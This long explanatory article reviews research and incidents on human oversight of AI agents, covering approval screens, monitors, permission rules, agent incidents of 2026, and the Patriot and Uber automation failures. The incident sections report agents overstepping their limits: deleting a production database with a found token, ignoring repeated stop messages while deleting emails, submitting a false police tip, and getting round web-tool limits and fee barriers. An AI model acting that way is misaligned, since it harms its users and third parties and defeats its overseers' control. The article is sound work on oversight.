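| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
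| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last, and about 22 of those points came from adding facts. The ledger contains the same facts as the log but organises them better. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so organising the facts may have made no difference to safety. It saved people about five seconds per decision.

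The ordinary prompt therefore accounts for some of the unsafe approvals. But people with the ledger still approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, even though the decisive fact was directly above the buttons. These included 7 of the 40 requests whose problem was visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. The ledger was no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

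The fuller screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests, 14% with the ledger compared with 8% with the ordinary prompt. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and these rates still held, reviewers would refuse about 190 more legitimate requests and spend roughly 15 more hours reading for each additional unsafe request the ledger stopped. That might be acceptable for bank transfers, but hardly for every file an agent opens.

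The rates probably wouldn't hold outside the study, though. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave people a good reason to stay alert. The participants were also unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis (commit to it publicly before seeing the data).

The statements on the ledger were also always correct, whereas a real product would need software to trace where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, which flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless cases. When they let it block actions by itself, successful attacks against one small model fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. A monitor accurate enough to write the ledger may therefore be more useful for blocking actions than for informing a reviewer.

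### Finding the mistake in finished work

People also review agents' work after it is finished, when there is much more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser for the user. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

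The first study used the agent's normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right figure.

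For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a written answer with links to the supporting screenshots. The third, which they call a specification, listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests.

Participants recognised wrong answers in 9 of 23 judgements (39%) with the flowchart, 12 of 23 (52%) with the linked text and 15 of 23 (65%) with the specification. With so few judgements and different tasks for each display, some of the difference may be due to luck or easier questions. The specification also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the other two.

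People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart showed little more than an outline of sensible steps, which is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

The third study compared the normal display with a new one that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants judged four answers, two right and two wrong, with each display. They found errors in 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the normal one, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%.

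The published averages imply that this small gain came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers, since they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They also became more confident in the errors they missed, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the cause was the green ticks beside completed requirements, which also appeared when the agent's own record wrongly listed a requirement as met.

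With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference in results between the two displays. Few people would do that at work for an unimportant answer.

### A cheap check on a fly's legs

A good process outline can keep a reviewer from noticing a wrong answer. Reviewers can also overlook a wrong process when the answer looks good. Passi and Singh (2026) describe such a case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, from a computational biology laboratory where they observed researchers testing agents on ordinary lab tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be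 close to the average, so the result passed the automatic check. The lead researcher discovered the shortcut only when the team reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

Reviewing everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning a few cues chosen to reveal a consequential failure while someone can still act on it.

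The lead researcher had such a cue for another task, in which the agent classified whether a fly's leg was on the ground or moving. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, an expert can see at a glance that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

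The plot doesn't reveal every error. One programming language the lab uses counts video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The lines would still alternate and the plot would still look plausible. The fieldwork doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch with such cues, but it fits a result that *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites from five earlier experiments with 731 participants. In those experiments, explanations made people less likely to accept a computer's mistakes only if checking was less work than doing the task. Checking the leg plot is much less work than doing the task, but checking a 7,230-word log probably isn't.

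### Deciding before the agent starts

People could also settle some questions before an agent needs an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

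One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to each participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that had to approve every action and 54% in the group with the automated reviewer. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 points less than the approval group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer group, but only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The two comparison groups let nearly all the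 necessary actions go ahead, so they weren't simply refusing everything. Completion was also high in the rules group.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. They usually agreed when asked, and they had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but participants seldom chose them. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked no necessary action, only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

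The prompts were worded identically in all three groups, so wording can't explain why people approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw when they decided on everything, but 67% when the prompt came from their own "ask" rule. Part of the difference may be selection, because people who chose "never" for a category no longer saw prompts about it. But selection doesn't explain why the rules group blocked less in total, since the total includes everything that "never" blocked. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already taken care of safety. Yan didn't test this, but participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

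Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant who lets the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight may like the idea, and nobody lost real money or privacy in the simulation. Yan also assigned late recruits only to the rules group to increase its size. Without them, the group had only 16 people, but the gap between using rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

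A reasonable explanation for all the "ask" rules is that people often don't know what they want until they see what the agent is doing. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, when they recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent that users could pause or take over from at any time. Someone who asked the agent to buy toothpaste might think of the brand only when it picked the wrong one. Users also stepped in to correct errors, to get the agent past pages it couldn't handle, and sometimes to prevent a mistake they had seen before.

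People differed in when they intervened. One group intervened often and took turns with the agent. A second made short, early corrections and handed the task back, and a third waited until late and finished the task themselves. A fourth never intervened in the recorded tasks. Excluding this last group, people took over at roughly one step in seven.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict these moments, so that an agent would ask only when its user was likely to want a say. Sixteen people rated the resulting agent 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the original. But in the test data, the two general versions of the predictor each anticipated only 8 of 37 interventions. People like fewer interruptions, so the ratings don't show whether the agent asked at the moments that mattered. The participants were also in their twenties, and most of their own tasks involved looking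 up information, where failing to ask does little harm.

### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues wouldn't expect a better interface to be enough. They argue that current agents wear down the judgement of the people who supervise them, and that explanations depend on that same judgement. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's careless approval counts as a success, and the agent learns to write confident, easily skimmed plans that make the next approval even more careless.

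The user studies were far too short to confirm this. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes, Hossain's about 20, and Grunde-McLaughlin's an hour. But the studies do show that rested people approve many bad actions, so fatigue can't be the whole problem.

Of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, deliberate friction has the most evidence behind it. It means making people think before they can accept a machine's suggestion, for example by having them record their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Stricter versions led to better decisions, but people found them less pleasant to use. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike such systems, which gives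 companies little reason to build them.

The effect is also unreliable. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce people's bias towards an AI's recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Friction has to make people think to be effective. An ordinary permission prompt also makes people stop, but Yan's participants still approved 40% of the overreaching actions when they had to decide on every one.

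Two less prominent items on Mitchell and colleagues' list have more direct support: fixed limits on what an agent may do without approval, and automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. Yan's "never" rules are an example of the first and Hossain's monitor is an example of the second. Both stopped actions that people would often have approved. They leave less for the overseer to catch, but don't make anyone a better overseer.

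Breaks, shorter shifts and task rotation are so far only proposals for people who supervise agents. The old vigilance experiments make them plausible, but even the fresh testers in Anthropic's August study blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so a well-timed break is unlikely to raise the rate much above that.

Mitchell and colleagues also favour planting known errors in an agent's work, and suggest a break or retraining for reviewers who miss them. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews.

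The case for regular practice without AI rests on evidence, some of it from doctors, that skills fade. This evidence doesn't show whether an hour of unaided work a week is enough to prevent that. Finding out would take a trial that follows reviewers for months, some with practice and some without, and counts the errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for research of this kind.

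## Three incidents in which nobody stopped the agent in time

The people in these experiments had something to review, time to review it and buttons that worked. In each of three incidents in 2026, one of these was missing. An agent deleted a company's database before anyone could react, another kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop, and a third sent the police a false tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks.

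*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such failures into twelve modes, derived from 695 publicly documented incidents involving anything from chatbots to coding agents. One incident can involve several modes. In "no timely intervention", people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop the action before it takes effect. In an "intervention or handoff failure", someone notices the problem and tries to stop the agent but doesn't regain control. In "failure goes undetected", nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people. The paper separates modes by what the people involved could have done, because someone who had no time to act needs a different remedy from someone whose stop button didn't work.

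### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted its production database on Friday, 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Nearly everything else about the incident comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

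By Crane's account, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into trouble with login credentials, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an access token to do this, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also be used to delete volumes.

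The agent sent Railway one command to delete a volume, and Railway deleted it in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to contain the production data. It also contained the backups, because Railway stored them in the same place.

PocketOS was responsible for supervising the agent, but Crane doesn't mention whether anyone was watching or whether Cursor had to ask before running commands. Watching would hardly have helped, because nobody can notice, understand and cancel a deletion in nine seconds, and PocketOS had no way to cancel it. Wang and colleagues list the case under "no timely intervention". In 54 of the 60 incidents in that category, the agent was working largely on its own.

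An approval prompt would have paused the command but might not have saved the database. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show that it held production data. A reviewer who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. This would work better if the confirmation request also showed which live service was using the volume.

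A delay would have been more reliable. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If Railway had held every deletion for an hour, he could have cancelled this one even though nobody had reviewed the command.

On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether the data was recoverable. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that it was, but advises caution about the details.

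Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his post, and he had an interest in blaming his suppliers. Part of his evidence is the agent's "confession". When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. This may be correct, but a language model produces such an explanation after the event, from the conversation so far, so it isn't a log of what caused the action.

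### Stop messages that stopped nothing

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February, she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. She had come to trust it after it worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to".

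The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a session outgrows that limit, the agent compresses the earlier text. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during this step, called compaction.

Willison reproduced her post with a description of her screenshots. They show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. It was running commands to clear the inbox, including a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except for emails on a list to keep. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The commands continued, so she ran to the computer and ended every process the agent was using. By then, it had removed more than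 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

Yue was about as qualified as an operator could be. She could see the commands on her phone, understood them within about a minute, and had the authority to stop them. But from her phone she could only send another message, which had no effect. Sterz and colleagues would call this a pseudo-option. Wang and colleagues classify the case as an intervention or handoff failure, and observe that users who regained control of an agent generally had to do so from outside the interface they used to direct it.

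Compaction explains why the agent lost the original instruction, but not why it ignored three new ones. It may have read incoming messages only after finishing a batch of work, or the model may have received them and carried on. Either way, OpenClaw's software could have ended the process as soon as a stop command arrived, without leaving the decision to the model. Kill switches in automated trading work on the same principle.

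Before she started, Yue could have taken the simpler precaution of giving the agent permission to read emails but not to delete them. That would have been enough for it to make suggestions, which were all she had asked for.

This account relies on Yue's posts and screenshots. The screenshots support the order of events, but the explanation about compaction is her own diagnosis. The lasting damage is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe the deletions as irreversible, but the visible commands moved emails to the trash, and Gmail normally lets users restore them from there for 30 days.

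The weeks of good results showed only that the agent worked on small inboxes, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Anyone who gradually removes human approval as an agent succeeds at more tasks has to ask whether the next task could fail in a way the earlier ones couldn't.

### A false tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

In July, Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder and was on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page and asking the police to get in touch.

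The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the model left the name and contact fields empty. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* notes that officials didn't explain why it went to spam, so it is hard to say how much luck was involved.

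| Date in 2026 | Days after the tip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | 0 | The model submits the tip |
| 28 September | 72 | Anthropic discovers it and stops the test |
| 7 October | 81 | Anthropic informs the police |
| 9 October | 83 | Anthropic publishes its report |

ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese trade report, says Anthropic notified the police on 8 October, the date the police gave, after finishing its technical checks. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

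Anthropic was responsible for the test and had a complete record of what the model did. The police had the tip on file but could not have known that a machine had written it. Only people at Anthropic could have recognised the mistake, and for ten weeks none of them did. Nobody was in the loop or on the loop, which left only review afterwards, and Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, far too often for people to read every record. It began a systematic review in July, but ITmedia reports that the review at first covered mainly cybersecurity tests and only later included tests on live websites.

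Anthropic also introduced an automatic check during these weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it checks for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. The Philadelphia test was supposed to use the internet, so the classifier would probably not have reacted to a form.

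Daily review of submitted forms would have shortened the delay, but the tip would still have gone out. Anthropic could have prevented this by blocking form submissions or running the test on copies of websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and other incidents, and says that all of them had minimal real-world impact. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also added automatic blocks. These stopped every reported case in Anthropic's tests, but the company already knew about those cases. The US government now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

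Police records confirm that the tip arrived. Anthropic itself provided the account of the model's instructions and behaviour, including the view that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting incidents on 17 June, a month before the Philadelphia tip, but the tip fits their description of a failure that goes undetected. They found 152 such failures. The real share is probably higher, because they rely on public reports, and failures that nobody notices are rarely reported. The tip became public only because Anthropic searched its own records.

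### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

All three agents had been given written rules, but Yue's rule disappeared. The rule that Cursor's agent quoted in its confession prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. It didn't cover deleting a storage volume, which is worse but isn't a git command. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

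A model processes an instruction in its prompt together with everything else in its context, such as the user's goal, error messages and the contents of files. The instruction makes some actions less likely. It works only if it is in the context when the model chooses an action, and if the model applies it to the case at hand and assesses the situation correctly. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had clear instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times anyway because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow.

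A limit enforced outside the agent works regardless of which instructions are still in the model's context or whether its assumptions are correct. If a token permits only changes to web domains, the hosting company's server refuses a request to delete a volume. Crane calls system prompts, by contrast, "advisory, not enforcing".

Instructions can still make a large difference. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, describes a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding agents. When the researchers removed one sentence about getting the user's consent, the share of runs in which Claude Code went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%. This is a good reason to include such a sentence, though a full context window might erase it.

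The same report covers a second study, in which three coding agents received 2,208 incomplete requests for work on computer infrastructure. They crossed at least one limit in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Warnings about the consequences did not make them significantly less likely to go ahead when the target was unclear, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS.

Enforced limits fail too, usually because someone set them too loosely. Wang and colleagues describe a case at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, where changes to production normally needed approval from two people. In December 2025, the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug and bypassed this rule. It deleted and recreated an environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

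Agents may also try to get around limits. Several Claude models used link-shortening services to get past length limits Anthropic had placed on their web tools, and one took working access tokens from a file on a local government's website to reach data that normally required a fee. Anthropic calls this behaviour persistence. As the PocketOS incident showed, a developer who restricts one token also has to consider every other token the agent can find.

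Access rights can't enforce every preference. No email setting limits an agent to deleting only what Yue would agree to lose. Instead, the agent could list the emails to delete, and a separate program could delete them once she had approved the list. Her instruction to OpenClaw also called for her approval, but it kept her in the loop only as long as the agent retained it.

### Were access rights and backups to blame?

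Some commentators attribute the PocketOS deletion to ordinary carelessness with access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* faults the company for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* also partly blames a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane says instead that the agent was working in staging and found a token whose powers PocketOS didn't know about. The company was still partly at fault, since it had left the token in a file the agent could read.

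For PocketOS, the objection is mostly right. An employee with the same token and the same wrong assumption could have deleted the database just as quickly. With a current backup stored elsewhere, PocketOS might have been running again within hours. Crane himself asks for narrower tokens and separate backups. If PocketOS had added a human supervisor and changed nothing else, that person would have had nine seconds to intervene.

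The objection is weaker for Yue's inbox. Read-only access would have prevented the damage as long as she wanted only suggestions. But once she wanted the agent to delete the emails she had approved, it would have needed delete permission, and she would have needed a way to stop it from her phone. A backup would have limited her losses in either case.

Poor access controls and backups explain little about the Philadelphia tip. The form was open to anyone, so the model needed no special access to the police site, and a backup can't undo a false statement once an investigator has acted on it. Anthropic could have restricted what the agent was able to send. But nobody noticed the tip for 72 days, which was plainly a failure of oversight, and better access rights at the police department would not have shortened that time. To catch it sooner, someone at Anthropic would have had to read the record,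 or a program would have had to flag it for them.

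## Seconds to override a missile battery and a test car

Nobody at PocketOS could have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. Armies and carmakers do put trained people next to fast machines, with working controls and orders to intervene. This arrangement has still failed, and official investigators have examined two fatal cases in detail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

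### A minute to hold fire

Patriot is an air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and a small crew at a control station oversees the missile launchers. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems for the US Army, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the crew authorises it, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it, so the crew is on the loop. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

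The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception.

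In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. That is much longer than nine seconds, but they had few ways to use it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no view of the wider air traffic and could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all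 coalition aircraft used.

The information they had was misleading. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover weapons from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to meet those criteria. The aircraft also sent no identification reply, which seemed to confirm the classification, but its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the airmen didn't know about. *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, a Breaking Defense article about the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, reports the general problem that people who get all their data from a machine are not an independent check on it.

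Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. And if the object had been a real missile, the crew might have died if they had waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence.

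### An order to get ready

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to be prepared, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. Its missile searched for a target with its own seeker and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

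On paper, this arrangement had a human in the loop, but the person didn't realise that the order amounted to approval.

In the official summary, the order to fire was deliberate. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre had each mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

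It is hard to choose between the two accounts. Hawley worked on the Army's later study of the shootdowns, but he was writing 14 years after them. Central Command's summary was written closer to the event, but it doesn't explain how operators confused a plane with a much faster missile, whereas a false track would explain it. The second look failed in either case. If Central Command is right, three groups of people agreed, but they were probably relying on the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

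The sources also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit could get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

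### More control or better operators

Patriot also succeeded in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. None of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths.

Patriot engaged only 11 targets in total, and two of them were friendly aircraft. Someone deciding whether to fire needs to know how often a reported missile is real. Here it was at most nine times in eleven, and less if crews also dismissed some false alarms without firing. The system looks much more reliable when errors are counted per flight, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, or about 20,000 for each wrongful shootdown. This is the same base rate problem as with the coding classifier.

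The board concluded that largely automatic operation, with operators who trusted the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the identification system, which had already performed poorly in exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. These two measures would protect pilots without relying on anyone's judgement in the final minute.

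Hawley agrees that the Army trusted Patriot naively. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But he is less hopeful about operator control. The general who asked for the Army's study described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that even for a well-trained crew, reliable supervision of complex automation is "an unreasonable performance expectation".

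Training can still help with part of this. Before the war, it consisted largely of rote drills. The British inquiry found that it had focused on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they know when to trust the system less. The Army started teaching trainees to question the software's classifications, but by 2017 it hadn't made training much longer and still moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient. The same kinds of mistakes recurred in tests when events departed from the script.

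Hawley relies mostly on his own experience, and he has a reason to emphasise his warnings because they went unheeded. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also identified crews' training to trust the system as a problem. Official policy was partly responsible for the crews' automation bias. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks for earlier causes, using the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases in an argument about how armed forces buy and develop software.

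Hawley would keep the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, people can't approve each shot fast enough, and an operator who trusts the system too little is then also a danger.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

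The directive doesn't require anyone to approve every shot. It explicitly provides for weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. In a 2018 white paper, the US government explained that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who switches a battery to automatic because a missile attack is coming has arguably exercised judgement in this sense, even if nobody approves the individual launches.

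The directive's more specific requirements apply before a weapon is used. Operators need adequate training and an interface they can readily understand. The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must be designed to break off an engagement or get operator input if it can't finish within the time and area its commander intended. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

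These requirements would probably have protected the Tornado better than another approval step. A realistic test for Iraq would have included thousands of friendly flights, some with broken transponders. But the effect of such requirements depends a lot on how strictly officials apply them. American air defence had been legally required to have "positive human control" for roughly 20 years when Hawley wrote, and he says the requirement had little effect. Nobody had clearly defined it, and officials could consider it met if somebody was at the control station.

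The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still in force in spring 2026. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires it to report waivers too.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Humans were involved in both Patriot shootdowns, and none of these statements settles who has to approve what, or with how much time and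 information.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was paying attention but had poor information. The operator of the test car in Tempe could have seen the danger through the windscreen.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph with one employee in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

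| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, none of them predicted to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | Herzberg is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
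| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second block on braking begins without an alert |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The block ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it detected an emergency. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect her steady movement across the road. Its designers also hadn't built it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

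Uber had introduced the one-second block to keep the car from braking violently on false alarms. When the system detected a hazard that required hard braking, it used that second to verify the hazard. Uber expected the operator to take over if the hazard was real, but the car didn't alert her until the second was over. Even then, the system was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the car slowed down gradually.

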